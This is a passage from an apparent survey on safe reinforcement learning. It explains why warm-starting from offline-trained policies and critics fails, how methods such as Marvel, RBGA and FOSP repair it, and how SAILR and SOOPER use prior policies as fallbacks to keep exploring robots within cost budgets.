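Korniak and colleagues compared a critic pre-trained on 64 simulated pick-up tasks with one trained from scratch. On new objects and in new rooms, the pre-trained critic gave a much higher success rate at first. The gap closed after one round of further training, and the pre-trained critic was behind from then on. The researchers suggest that it may have lost plasticity, meaning that its long earlier training made it slower to learn, but they didn't identify the cause.

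The experiment contained no hazards, and nobody knows whether safety critics behave the same way. Even if they do, pre-training would help in the first episodes, when an untrained agent does most of its damage. A designer could use the pre-trained critic to screen actions at the start while a new one learns from the target task, then switch to the new one once it predicts failures more accurately. The new critic would need some failures or near-failures to learn from, and the better the pre-trained critic works, the fewer of these there will be.

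## Why does starting from an offline-trained policy often fail, and what repairs it?

An agent can learn a complete policy offline, from recordings of other robots or drivers, but it often gets worse when it continues training online on the real task. It may stop exploring, lose reward it could already earn, or exceed its cost budget. The pre-training methods described so far mostly carried over one piece of knowledge, such as a safety critic or a guide. Offline training carries over a policy, a reward critic, a cost critic and sometimes a Lagrange multiplier, and the critics and the multiplier cause much of the trouble.

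### Learning from recordings alone

In offline safe reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state. It must solve a CMDP without trying any actions itself, so it has to estimate the cost of any policy that differs from the recorded behaviour.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in these estimates matter more for cost than for reward. If the agent overestimates the reward of every policy by 10, the best policy still ranks first. Cost, however, is compared with a fixed limit. If the limit is 20, a policy that really costs 22 looks safe when the estimate is 3 too low, and one that costs 18 looks unsafe when the estimate is 3 too high. Offline policies therefore tend to be either unsafe or too cautious. Chemingui,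 Deshwal and colleagues (2025) report similar trouble with offline Lagrangian methods in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. These methods may oscillate, diverge or learn policies that earn almost no reward.

Recordings also tend to contain few accidents. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies the extreme case in which the data include no unsafe steps, so the agent also needs a description of the constraint.

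Online training should correct such errors. Copying the offline-trained policy and critics into it seems natural because the policy can already do part of the task, the critics already predict reward and cost, and many online algorithms use the same kinds of network.

### A head start that disappears

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, tested this on several simulated tasks. In BallCircle, a ball earns reward for circling and incurs cost when it leaves a marked zone. An offline algorithm called CPQ produced a policy with a reward of 166.0 and a cost of 11.0, within the budget of 20. They then continued training online with SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that encourages varied actions. The agent ran three episodes per update.

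| BallCircle, reward/cost | After 100 updates | After 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain warm start | 54.7/0.0 | 176.6/18.5 |
| From scratch | 170.8/88.9 | 241.7/10.9 |
| Marvel | 580.3/19.2 | 603.9/19.8 |

The plain warm start copied the policy and both critics unchanged. After 100 updates, it had lost two thirds of its offline reward and was using none of its cost budget. After 500, it had barely improved on the policy it started with. The agent trained from scratch was more than four times over budget at the first measurement, but it finished with more reward than the warm start. Marvel, Chen and colleagues' method, starts from the same offline policy and critics but repairs the critics before online training begins and controls the multiplier differently.

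### Critics that overrate unfamiliar danger

An offline agent can't check its predictions, so it may choose an action only because a critic wrongly rates it highly. Offline algorithms guard against this by making unfamiliar actions look bad. CPQ uses a second network to generate actions unlike those in the recordings, and trains the cost critic to predict a high cost for them. Most recorded steps have a cost of zero, so the critic ends up predicting almost no cost for familiar actions and a high cost for everything else.

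Suppose all the recordings show a robot driving along the wall, which earns a reward of 5 at no cost. A route across the middle of the floor would earn 10 at a cost of 2, but the offline critic predicts a cost of 30. With a cost multiplier of 0.65, the wall route scores 5 and the middle route scores 10 − 0.65 × 30, or −9.5. With the true cost, the middle route would score 8.7 and the robot would take it.

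Online training drops the penalty on unfamiliar actions, but the robot still can't correct the prediction without visiting the middle. An over-cautious safety critic causes the same problem.

In CPQ, the error also affects the reward critic, which excludes future reward from any action whose predicted cost is above a limit. If the cost critic wrongly predicts costs above that limit for actions in the middle of the floor, the reward critic also undervalues the routes that lead there.

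### A multiplier on the wrong scale

The Lagrange multiplier doesn't transfer either. In BallCircle, Chen and colleagues got a value of about 1,500 from the offline algorithm BEAR-Lagrangian, while SAC-Lagrangian needed only about 0.65 online. CPQ provides no useful starting value because its policy update discards actions with a high predicted cost instead of weighing cost against reward.

Chen and colleagues don't explain why the offline value is so large, but the bias that Liu and colleagues describe could produce it. Suppose a policy's true cost is 15, the budget is 20 and the offline estimate stays at 25. The policy is safe, but the update rule calculates an excess of 5 in every round. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier grows by 0.5 per round and reaches 1,500 after 3,000 rounds. In online training, real episodes would have shown that the policy was within budget.

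One update shows what a bad starting value does. Leaving out the term that keeps actions varied, SAC-Lagrangian shifts the policy towards the action with the highest value of

predicted reward − λ × predicted cost

Suppose the agent can choose between three actions, the critics are accurate and the budget is again 20:

| Action | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.65 | Score at λ = 1,500 |
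|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 10 | 50 | 43.5 | **−14,950** |
| Balanced | 80 | 15 | 80 | **70.3** | −22,420 |
| Reckless | 100 | 60 | **100** | 61 | −89,900 |

With a multiplier of 0.65, the policy moves towards the balanced action, which earns the most reward within the budget, but with a multiplier of zero it moves towards the reckless action. If the next episodes have a cost of 60, a step size of 0.001 raises the multiplier by 0.04. The balanced action scores higher after twelve such updates, but at three episodes per update, the agent has by then run 36 episodes at three times its budget.

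When the multiplier is 1,500, an extra 30 units of reward can't make up for one extra unit of cost, so the policy moves towards the careful action. That action's cost is 10 below the budget, which lowers the multiplier by only 0.01 per update. The balanced action scores better than the careful one only once the multiplier falls below 6. That takes almost 150,000 updates, whereas Chen and colleagues' BallCircle runs lasted 500.

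Some offline methods avoid continuously adjusting a multiplier. Chemingui and colleagues let a simple trial-and-error algorithm choose among a few fixed values, and found that two were enough for good results. Liu and colleagues' method and *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) take the desired cost as an input when the policy runs. These methods may give better offline policies, but a Lagrangian algorithm that continues training online still has to find its own multiplier.

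### Re-estimating the critics before going online

Marvel begins with a step called value pre-alignment. It keeps the offline policy fixed and retrains both critics on the same recordings, starting from their offline weights. For each recorded step, the critics learn to match these targets:

- Reward critic: r + γ × average of [Q(s′, a′) − α log π₀(a′|s′)]
- Cost critic: c + γ × average of [Q_c(s′, a′) − α_c log π₀(a′|s′)]

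Here r and c are the recorded reward and cost, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over the actions a′ that the offline policy π₀ might choose in s′. The targets no longer contain the penalty on unfamiliar actions, so the critics estimate the reward and cost that π₀ would accumulate if it kept acting.

The log terms raise both estimates where the policy spreads its probability over many actions. In the experiments, α was 0.001 and α_c was 0.0005, which gives the reward estimate the larger bonus and encourages the agent to explore. The whole step uses existing data rather than new episodes, so it adds no collisions.

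Chen and colleagues prove that after K rounds, the critic's error is at most a fraction γᴷ of its original error, plus an error that depends on the amount of data and how well it covers the offline policy's behaviour. With γ = 0.99, that fraction is about 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. But the theorem averages the error over situations that the offline policy visits, so it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for the new actions the agent should try online. In practice, the repaired critics overestimated the value of these actions. Chen and colleagues regard this as useful at first, because it makes the agent explore.

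To see whether the repair worked, they let the offline policy act in the simulator and compared the results with the critics' predictions. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the critic's ranking is entirely correct, 0 if it is no better than chance, and −1 if it is exactly reversed. Order matters more than exact values because the policy update compares actions with each other.

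| Critic and task | Starts taken from the recordings: before → after | Random starts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, BallCircle | −0.39 → 0.83 | −0.24 → 0.57 |
| Cost, BallCircle | 0.17 → 0.83 | −0.25 → 0.36 |
| Reward, CarRun | −0.51 → 0.83 | −0.11 → −0.01 |
| Cost, CarRun | −0.43 → 0.49 | −0.24 → 0.13 |

Before the repair, all but one of the correlations were negative, so the critics tended to rank good choices below bad ones. That alone could explain why a warm start loses reward. After the repair, the rankings were mostly right for familiar starts. But from random starts in CarRun, the reward critic was still no better than chance, and the cost critic was only slightly better. Marvel still did well in CarRun, perhaps because the offline policy already earned almost as much reward as Marvel's final policy. Marvel mainly had to reduce the policy's cost from 72.0 to below 20, which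 may not require good predictions about unfamiliar places.

The reward critic turned out to need the repair more than the cost critic did. In BallCircle, Chen and colleagues repaired different parts and compared the final results:

| Repair | Final reward/cost |
|---|---|
| Cost critic only | 64.1/5.3 |
| Reward critic only | 364.7/11.2 |
| Both, without the log terms | 511.3/16.9 |
| Both, with the log terms | 603.9/19.8 |
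| Both, but with new critics instead of the offline ones | 1.2/51.0 |

An agent with only its cost critic repaired remained far too cautious, so overestimating cost can't be the whole explanation. The offline critics are still worth keeping, even though their predictions were badly ordered, because starting from them worked much better than training new ones for the same short time (last row).

### A controller that adjusts the multiplier

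Marvel doesn't try to convert the offline multiplier into an online one. It recalculates the multiplier as training proceeds, with a controller based on the one that Stooke and colleagues introduced:

λ = max(0, K_P × E + I + K_D × D)

- **E** is the recent cost minus the budget, smoothed over several updates. This term responds to the current excess.
- **I** is a running total of past excesses, each multiplied by K_I, and never falls below zero. It does the same job as the ordinary update rule and keeps up the pressure when a small excess persists.
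- **D** is the rise in smoothed cost over the last few updates, or zero if cost is falling. It raises the multiplier while cost is climbing.

The new part is that the strengths K_P, K_I and K_D also change. If c̄ is the average of recent costs and d is the budget, each update sets

K_P ← K_P × (1 + 0.05 × (c̄ − d) / c̄)

and does the same for K_I. With a budget of 20, an average cost of 40 strengthens the response by 2.5% per update, and an average cost of 10 weakens it by 5%. K_D grows when the cost fluctuates a lot and never shrinks. All three must stay between a tenth and ten times their starting values. The controller can therefore react strongly to a large excess and gently near the limit, where a controller with fixed strengths let the cost swing well above the budget. Chen and colleagues used the same settings in every task.

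Neither repair was enough alone. With repaired critics and the ordinary update rule starting from zero, the agent explored boldly and took much longer to bring its cost down. A hand-picked starting value of 0.65 fixed this in BallCircle, but a designer wouldn't know that value in advance. With the controller and unrepaired critics, the agent did little better than with the plain warm start.

### Where Marvel won and where it didn't

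The next table shows the results at the end of training, after 500 updates for the first four tasks and 4,000 for the last two. The budget was 20 throughout, and each result is an average of five runs.

| Task, reward/cost | Offline policy | Plain warm start | From scratch | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0/11.0 | 176.6/18.5 | 241.7/10.9 | 603.9/19.8 |
| BallRun | 262.0/3.0 | 132.2/23.0 | 315.2/5.6 | 306.6/5.5 |
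| CarCircle | 265.0/14.0 | 141.6/24.1 | 115.2/12.7 | 341.3/19.5 |
| CarRun | 544.0/72.0 | 391.4/16.9 | 293.5/7.2 | 547.5/18.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0/39.0 | 1.3/0.0 | 1.5/0.0 | 5.6/0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0/17.0 | 974.1/15.4 | 1,074.3/28.8 | 1,544.8/20.0 |

Marvel achieved higher reward than the plain warm start in all six tasks and finished within the cost budget each time. In BallRun, training from scratch reached a slightly higher final reward than Marvel (315.2 against 306.6) at almost the same cost. But after 100 updates, training from scratch had a cost of 75.4, against 5.8 for Marvel, so the warm start still avoided a lot of harm. In AntCircle, another method that combines an old and a new policy achieved higher reward than Marvel within the budget. In AntRun, Marvel barely improved on its starting point.

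These runs were short, which favours methods with a head start. Standard training on BallCircle uses about 1.5 million steps, far more than the agents had here, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training from scratch can do well given enough time. The results therefore show that Marvel learns faster, but not that it would still be ahead after a long run.

They also complicate the idea that a warm start fails because the agent becomes timid. That describes BallCircle and AntCircle, where the plain warm start had no cost at all after the first fifth of training. In the other four tasks it was over budget at that point. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it had a reward of 1,695.9 and a cost of 180.5, nine times the limit. Badly ordered critics can lead an agent into either mistake, which fits Liu and colleagues' point that a cost estimate can be wrong in both directions. (The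 paper contradicts itself on whether the plain warm start also used the adaptive controller. This probably matters little, since the controller alone changed the results so slightly.)

Marvel's repaired critics encourage exploration, and Chen and colleagues report that cost can still spike at the start of online training before the controller brings it down. When the offline policy came from BEAR-Lagrangian, Marvel's cost in CarRun was still 60.0 after 100 updates, or 300 episodes. Someone training a real vehicle would have to accept these high-cost episodes or prevent them some other way.

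Chen and colleagues plotted the highest reward so far against cumulative cost, and Marvel performed best. This is more useful than comparing final costs, but the highest reward may come from a policy that was over budget at the time. Constraint violation regret would measure the harm more directly.

A better offline algorithm can also remove much of the need for repair. Liu and colleagues' decision transformer, a network of the kind used in language models, predicts the next action from recent history and from targets for reward and cost. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it reached 521.7/18.3 in BallCircle and 328.7/18.1 in CarCircle without online training, or 86% and 96% of Marvel's final reward. A good offline policy can still deteriorate under simple online fine-tuning, which lowered the transformer's reward in both tasks and pushed it over budget in CarCircle.

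### Letting the old policy act first

Jump-Start RL (Uchendu et al., 2023) freezes the offline policy and uses it to guide a new one. The offline policy controls the beginning of each episode, and the new policy controls the rest. In a 200-step episode, the offline policy might act for the first 150 steps, then in later stages of training for 100, 50 and finally none.

Jump-Start RL creates a curriculum within the episode. At first the new policy only has to finish a task that the guide has nearly completed, and it takes on a longer part as it improves. The guide hands over control at a set time, whether or not the situation is dangerous. In SaGui, by contrast, the student acts first and the safe guide takes over after the first safety cost.

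Jump-Start RL did badly in Chen and colleagues' comparison. After 100 updates in BallCircle, its reward was −7.6 and its cost 137.5, and by the end the cost had risen to 165.4, more than eight times the budget. It finished with a cost above 90 in four of the six tasks and earned almost no reward in the other two. Chen and colleagues had given it their adaptive controller but left its critics uncorrected, and they blame the critics for the failure. The method was designed for tasks without a cost limit, and its frozen guide can't stop the new policy from doing damage after the handover.

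*Guided Online Distillation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) got much better results with the same handover. Its guide was a large decision transformer trained on expert demonstrations, and the new policy was a small network that could run about ten times faster. A critic normally has to predict what will happen if the *current* policy continues, but with this handover much of the data comes from the guide. Li and colleagues therefore trained the new policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns from the better outcomes in the data, whichever policy produced them. For comparison, they tried CVPO, a safe algorithm whose critics evaluate the current policy.

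| Task | Guide alone | CVPO from scratch | IQL from scratch | CVPO with guide | IQL with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal, reward/cost | 16.4/49.9 | 19.8/24.3 | 22.8/20.4 | 28.4/12.2 | 30.5/10.8 |
| Car Button, reward/cost | 26.5/20.8 | 27.1/8.8 | 28.9/12.5 | 30.5/7.1 | 42.0/6.5 |
| Simulated driving, success rate | 54% | 58% | 40% | 62% | 73% |

In the two robot tasks, the guide raised the reward and lowered the cost with either algorithm, and the new policy became much safer than the guide. In the driving task, which replays recorded traffic, the guide helped both algorithms reach their destinations more often. IQL's cost in that task fell from 2.57 to 1.15 with the guide, but CVPO's rose from 1.05 to 1.25.

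The two studies differ in too many ways to identify one reason for the contrast. Li and colleagues had about 100,000 near-optimal demonstrations for each robot task, while the guide in BallCircle earned little more than a quarter of the reward that Marvel reached. Li and colleagues also found that a better guide led to a better final policy. They combined cost with reward at a fixed weight, so their IQL agents had no multiplier to adjust. The demonstrations came from other agents that had learned by trial and error in the simulator, and the table doesn't include any harm those agents did.

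### A smoother handover with a running budget

In *RBGA* (October 2026), Yu, Zhou and colleagues applied these ideas to simulated robot hands that pass or throw a ball to each other. Cost arises when a finger joint bends too far, and the budget is 30 per episode. They cited Chen and colleagues' diagnosis of mismatched critics and multipliers, and avoided the problem by starting the new policy and its critics from scratch, so only the frozen guide comes from offline training. The multiplier starts near zero and can't exceed 5.

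Their method limits the guide to a random number of steps at the start of each episode. The maximum shrinks gradually from 75, the full episode, to zero over the first 40% of training. While the guide is eligible, the program makes a choice at every step:

1. It works out the remaining budget, as Simmer does.
2. Both policies propose an action, and a cost critic predicts the remaining cost for each.
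3. The guide's action goes ahead if its predicted cost fits the remaining budget and is at most 1 higher than that of the new policy's action.
4. Otherwise, the new policy's action goes ahead if it fits the budget.
5. If neither fits, the action with the lower predicted cost goes ahead.

The published curves show RBGA with the best reward and success rate in the four main tasks, at a cost close to the limit. Several versions of Jump-Start RL's staged handover fluctuated widely or deteriorated sharply. Yu and colleagues attribute this to each new stage abruptly changing the situations in which the new policy has to act, and say that a random handover time spreads the change out. The results support Chen and colleagues' finding that Jump-Start RL is unreliable under a cost limit, but Yu and colleagues' explanation suggests a different cause. The experiments had only three runs per method and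 didn't test separately whether the critics or the multiplier spoil a direct warm start.

The budget check also starts late. The agent first collects 500,000 steps (more than 6,600 episodes) without learning, then trains for 2,000 iterations before the check begins. Yu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the guide can add to the new policy's excess cost, but with their settings the limit at the start of training is 37.5, more than the whole budget, even if cost predictions are perfect. They later ran a trained policy on a real robot hand, but all training took place in simulation.

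### When a warm start does work

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) argue in *FOSP* that warm starts can also fail because it is hard for an offline agent to earn reward, stay safe and remain close to the recorded behaviour at the same time. Their agents practise on experience predicted by a world model, a network that predicts the next camera image, reward and cost. These predictions become less reliable in situations that the recordings lack.

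FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a new one alongside it. Each policy proposes an action, and FOSP picks one at random, with a higher probability for the action with the better balance of predicted reward and cost. In each of five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images, fine-tuning raised the reward and lowered the cost. In Point Push, for example, reward rose from 4.0 to 13.2 and cost fell from 18.1 to 0.1.

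However, SafeDreamer, an existing world-model method, also improved on both measures in all five tasks when its training continued online without FOSP's second policy. A warm start therefore doesn't always fail. These figures compare only the beginning and the end, so performance could have declined temporarily in between. Cao and colleagues did find that the second policy made the transition to online training more stable.

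The two studies also disagree about the effect of having few costs in the data. Chen and colleagues say it makes the agent too cautious. When Cao and colleagues varied the mixture of their recordings, mostly safe data led to a policy with frequent violations, and mostly unsafe data led to an overcautious one. The algorithms may account for the difference. CPQ is designed to assign a high cost to unfamiliar actions, so it treats actions missing from the data as dangerous. A world model trained on few costs tends to predict few, so it can treat those same actions as safe. If so, a designer can't tell from the recordings alone whether an agent will be reckless or overcautious.

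The predictions may also need correction during online training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), the agent first learns from offline data what counts as costly, then updates this cost model with a few newly labelled episodes, because the agent's behaviour differs from the behaviour in the offline data.

Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned a real robot arm, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles that differed from those in its recordings. They ran 20 tests at each stage. The share of tests with a collision fell from 50% before fine-tuning to 20% afterwards in one task, and from 60% to 20% in another. During fine-tuning, the arm hit an obstacle in 40% of the tests in each task.

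## When can a prior policy keep every episode of learning within its limit?

A warm start copies a cautious prior policy into the agent, but further training can overwrite the caution, as it did in Chen and colleagues' HalfCheetah task. A designer can instead keep the prior policy unchanged as a fallback that takes control whenever the new policy is about to take too much risk. The new policy can still start as a copy of the prior policy, but it doesn't have to.

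Liu, Zhou and colleagues' guarantee applies to an agent that knows a safe policy, but only in tasks with finitely many states. The methods SAILR and SOOPER offer similar guarantees for robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

### Comparing each action with the backup policy's

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, developed SAILR for tasks in which an unsafe state ends the episode, so that safety means a low probability of failure. Before each step, the program makes two estimates. One is the probability of failure if the robot takes the proposed action and the backup policy drives from then on. The other is the probability if the backup policy drives immediately. The program blocks the action if

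Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

where the two Q values are these estimates, μ is the backup policy and η is a tolerance.

Suppose η is 0.05. In a state where the backup policy has a 28% chance of failing, SAILR allows an action with a 30% chance of failing. In a state where the backup policy has a 2% chance, it blocks an action with a 10% chance. A fixed threshold of 25%, like the one in SQRL, would block the first action and allow the second. SAILR's rule makes sense because the backup policy can hardly help in the first state, so intervening there would restrict the agent without making it much safer.

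After an intervention, the backup policy steers the robot to safety, but the agent's record of the episode ends at the blocked action, with a penalty of −1. A standard learning algorithm can train on these records without a Lagrange multiplier.

Wagener and colleagues prove that the probability of failure in training is at most the backup policy's estimated failure probability from the start of the episode, plus (η + σ) / (1 − γ), where η is the tolerance, σ allows for errors in the estimates and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and no errors, a tolerance of 0.001 can add up to 0.1 to the failure probability. A tolerance of 0.05 gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. The backup policy only has to be safe from the starting position, not from everywhere the agent might go.

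Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot that had to circle quickly inside a narrow region, with a backup policy that braked, and on a simulated half-cheetah that had to run while keeping one body part within a set height range. SAILR had far fewer violations in training than constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method. One version for the half-cheetah, which looked only one action ahead, had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once the backup policy was removed. Wagener and colleagues think this version blocked every action in some states. Once in such a state, the agent can't avoid the penalty, and it may accept it in exchange for reward earned earlier.

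The interventions also limit what the agent can learn. If the best route leads through states where the backup policy would intervene, the agent never gets to practise it. SAILR can refine its estimates as data come in, but there is no proof that interventions on the best route will become rarer.

### Cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, developed SOOPER for ordinary CMDPs, where the robot may touch a hazard and carry on. The prior policy comes from a simulator or from recorded data. Two further parts determine when it takes over:

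- **A learned model.** Several neural networks learn from all the experience so far to predict what each action will do. Where their predictions disagree, the program treats the model as uncertain.
- **A pessimistic estimate.** For each proposed action, the program estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy until the episode ends. It adds a penalty at every step in proportion to the model's uncertainty there.

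The exploring policy keeps control as long as

cost so far + pessimistic estimate < budget

Otherwise the prior policy takes over and drives for the rest of the episode. (The paper discounts later costs, which the examples here leave out.)

Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 6. The table shows two actions that the exploring policy might propose:

| Proposed action | Predicted cost | Uncertainty penalty | Estimate | Cost so far + estimate | Result |
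|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along a familiar gap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | Exploration continues |
| Through an unfamiliar gap | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 | Prior policy takes over |

The predicted costs are equal, so only the uncertainty triggers the fallback. If later episodes reduce the penalty for the unfamiliar gap to 1, the same action will pass.

The total of 11 is the estimate for an action that the robot now won't take, so the robot isn't yet bound to exceed its budget. One step earlier, the program had checked that the robot could take its previous action and then hand over to the prior policy at an expected total below 10. The rule therefore always keeps enough of the budget in reserve to cover the fallback's expected cost. SaGui's guide, by comparison, takes over after the first cost, however much of the budget remains.

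### Why simulated episodes end at the switch

The exploring policy learns from episodes simulated by the model, where mistakes do no harm. Whenever the switching rule would switch to the prior policy, the simulated episode ends. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point.

Suppose the prior policy would earn 40 from the robot's current position by taking a long way round. If the exploring policy proposes something too risky, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives 40. If the exploring policy finds a route that passes every check and earns 60, the agent receives 60. The agent therefore learns to act without the prior policy wherever it can earn more, and has no reason to avoid the prior policy elsewhere. SAILR's fixed penalty of −1 does not depend on how well the backup policy would have done.

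Wendl and colleagues tested this by letting simulated episodes continue past the switch. On a cart that swings up a pole and on a simulated race car, the agent kept incurring high costs because it got no training signal when it triggered the fallback. When episodes ended at the switch, costs fell and the agent used the prior policy less and less. Another variant kept the switching rule but trained the policy on costs directly, using the constrained algorithm CRPO. It was also safe, but it learned more slowly and earned less reward. The switching rule therefore keeps the agent safe, while ending episodes early helps it improve.

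The agent also earns a bonus in simulation for going where the model is uncertain. Without one, it might stick to actions that already pass the check and never collect the data that would let better ones pass. In the cart-and-pole task, a small bonus left the set of permitted behaviour too narrow, while a large one made the agent explore too much.

### What the two theorems promise

Under the first theorem, the expected cost of every training episode stays within the limit with high probability. This probability applies to the model rather than to single episodes. If the designer accepts a 5% chance of error, there is at least a 95% chance that the model's uncertainty range contains the truth throughout training. The limit then holds in every episode, but the guarantee no longer applies if the model is wrong.

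The second theorem shows that the agent's total shortfall in reward, compared with the best compliant policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, N, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound on the total is proportional to √N multiplied by a power of Γ, a measure of how much there is to learn about the environment. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on the total shortfall and halve the bound on the average. If Γ grows faster than about N to the power of 1/7, the bound no longer guarantees that the average shortfall shrinks.

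Neither theorem rules out a collision. Suppose the robot has spent 6 of its budget of 10, and the prior policy has a 2% chance of a crash that costs 100 and otherwise costs nothing. The expected further cost is 2, so the expected total is 8, which is within the budget, and exploration continues. If the robot hands over to the prior policy at that point in 1,000 episodes, it will crash about 20 times, at a total cost of 106 each time, and the guarantee will still hold. If people cross the floor, a designer would need to limit the probability of contact. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability limits on particular states to future work.

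In one respect, the switching rule is stricter than the budget. The robot in the earlier example has a budget of 5 and chooses with equal probability between a detour with no cost and a short cut with a cost of 10. This gamble is the best compliant policy, but even with a perfect model, the rule would block the short cut every time because 10 is more than 5. The second theorem therefore seems to apply only where the best policy doesn't depend on such gambles.

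The safety guarantee also covers the exploring policy and its backup policy together. Wendl and colleagues test them together too, so their results don't show whether the exploring policy would be safe alone. However, SAILR's theory bounds the risk after the backup policy is removed, provided the agent has nearly solved its training problem.

### Which conditions can a designer check?

SOOPER's theorems rest on four main assumptions:

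| Assumption | What it requires | Can a designer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random disturbances follow a bell curve and don't depend on earlier ones | Partly, from recordings |
| Smooth dynamics | A small change in state or action causes only a small change in the next state, the reward and the cost, with known limits | Hard near any contact |
| Calibrated model | The true behaviour lies within the model's uncertainty range for every state and action | Only where there are data |
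| Safe prior policy | Its expected cost from the start is within budget under every model that is plausible before training | Only as well as the range of models is known |

The noise assumption seems to matter least. Wendl and colleagues broke it by adding uniform noise of up to a quarter of full strength to the robots' controls. SOOPER still stayed within its limits, even though the prior policies had trained without this noise.

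The smoothness condition is harder to satisfy among hazards. A car's speed changes abruptly when it hits something, and in Safety Gym the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard zone. SOOPER's test tasks therefore don't meet the condition exactly. The theorems also need numerical limits on how fast things can change. A NeurIPS referee reviewing an earlier algorithm with the same kind of assumption objected that engineers rarely know such a limit beforehand, and that choosing a very high one to be safe slows exploration.

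Calibration is the condition most likely to fail without warning. SOOPER measures uncertainty by the disagreement between networks, but networks that learned from the same recordings can all make the same mistake. If none of the recordings includes wet gravel, all the networks may predict that the robot will brake as it does on dry gravel. The uncertainty penalty would then be too small on wet gravel. Engineers can correct a model's uncertainty against recorded data, but they learn little from this about places the robot hasn't been.

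The prior policy must be safe in the real environment, which the designer doesn't fully know. For most of the simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained it across many randomly altered simulators and added cost wherever the simulators' predictions differed. This makes the policy cautious, but it supports the conclusion that the policy is safe only if the real environment lies within the range of alterations. Trial runs on the real machine are weak evidence about rare accidents. After 100 episodes without a crash, the crash rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which at a cost of 100 per crash means an expected cost of 3 per episode.

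The prior policy doesn't need to be good at the task. On a crowded Safety Gym floor, three prior policies with different degrees of caution and different initial rewards all led to near-optimal final policies within the limit. But the second theorem requires the prior policy to be cautious enough that, wherever the robot is, the policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best compliant policy. Otherwise the switching rule could keep blocking good actions even after the model had become accurate.

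### Five simulated tasks with the wrong physics

In the main experiments, the prior policy was trained in one simulator and the agent then continued learning in another with different physics. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, walking with a two-legged robot and with a humanoid, reaching goals in Safety Gym, and driving a race car. The simulators differed in properties such as pole length, friction and motor strength. For the race car, the first simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground. Only the Safety Gym and race car tasks contain obstacles, none of which moves by itself. In the other tasks, the limits apply to the cart's position or the robot's joints.

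Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. All four began with the same prior policy, but CRPO and the primal-dual method used it only as a starting point. SOOPER kept its measured cost within the limit throughout training in all five tasks. In each task, its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was the only method to stay within the limit throughout training in a version of the cart-and-pole task with camera images.

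These costs are averages over 128 episodes, with five training runs per method. An average suits a guarantee about expected cost, but it doesn't show how high the cost was in the worst episodes.

A further test used PointGoal1, Level 1 of Safety Gym's Goal task with the Point robot. The prior policy learned offline from 2 million recorded steps, equivalent to 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods, but the published safety results don't include any harm done during the recorded steps.

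### Starting point and fallback tested separately

Another PointGoal1 experiment separated the two uses of a prior policy. The prior policy had learned to reach goals with a radius of 0.3, and the agent had to reach goals half that size. Training lasted 200 episodes.

| Exploring policy starts from | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | Prior policy (SOOPER) | Learned fastest |
| Prior policy | Braking (SAILR) | Within the limit, but learned more slowly |
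| Random weights | Prior policy | Did not learn the task in time |
| Random weights | Braking | Did not learn the task in time |

A simple fallback such as braking was enough to keep the robot within its limit, but the robot stops when the fallback takes over. The prior policy continues towards a goal, so the episode still provides useful experience. The last two rows show that a good fallback can't replace a good starting point, at least over so few episodes. SOOPER has no multipliers to carry over, so it avoids the problem that Chen and colleagues found with them in plain warm starts. Its frozen prior policy also limits the damage if the exploring policy gets worse.

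The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the fallback, because SOOPER and SAILR also differ in how they decide when to intervene and in what the agent learns from an intervention.

### A real car and three tyres

Wendl and colleagues also trained a small remote-controlled race car in the real world. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 control decisions per second, with delays in both its steering and its position measurements. The prior policy came from a simulator based on simple physics. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

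They then repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained offline on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving. The car again improved while staying within its limit. The simulator-trained policy had driven the car during these recordings, so a cautious policy existed before the offline training began.

The car can touch tyres and still stay within the limit. The cost of a contact is the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch adds little, and doubling the speed quadruples the cost. This measure is sensible for a toy car and rubber tyres, but the same limit would be hard to justify if the tyres were people.

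### A prior without a handover

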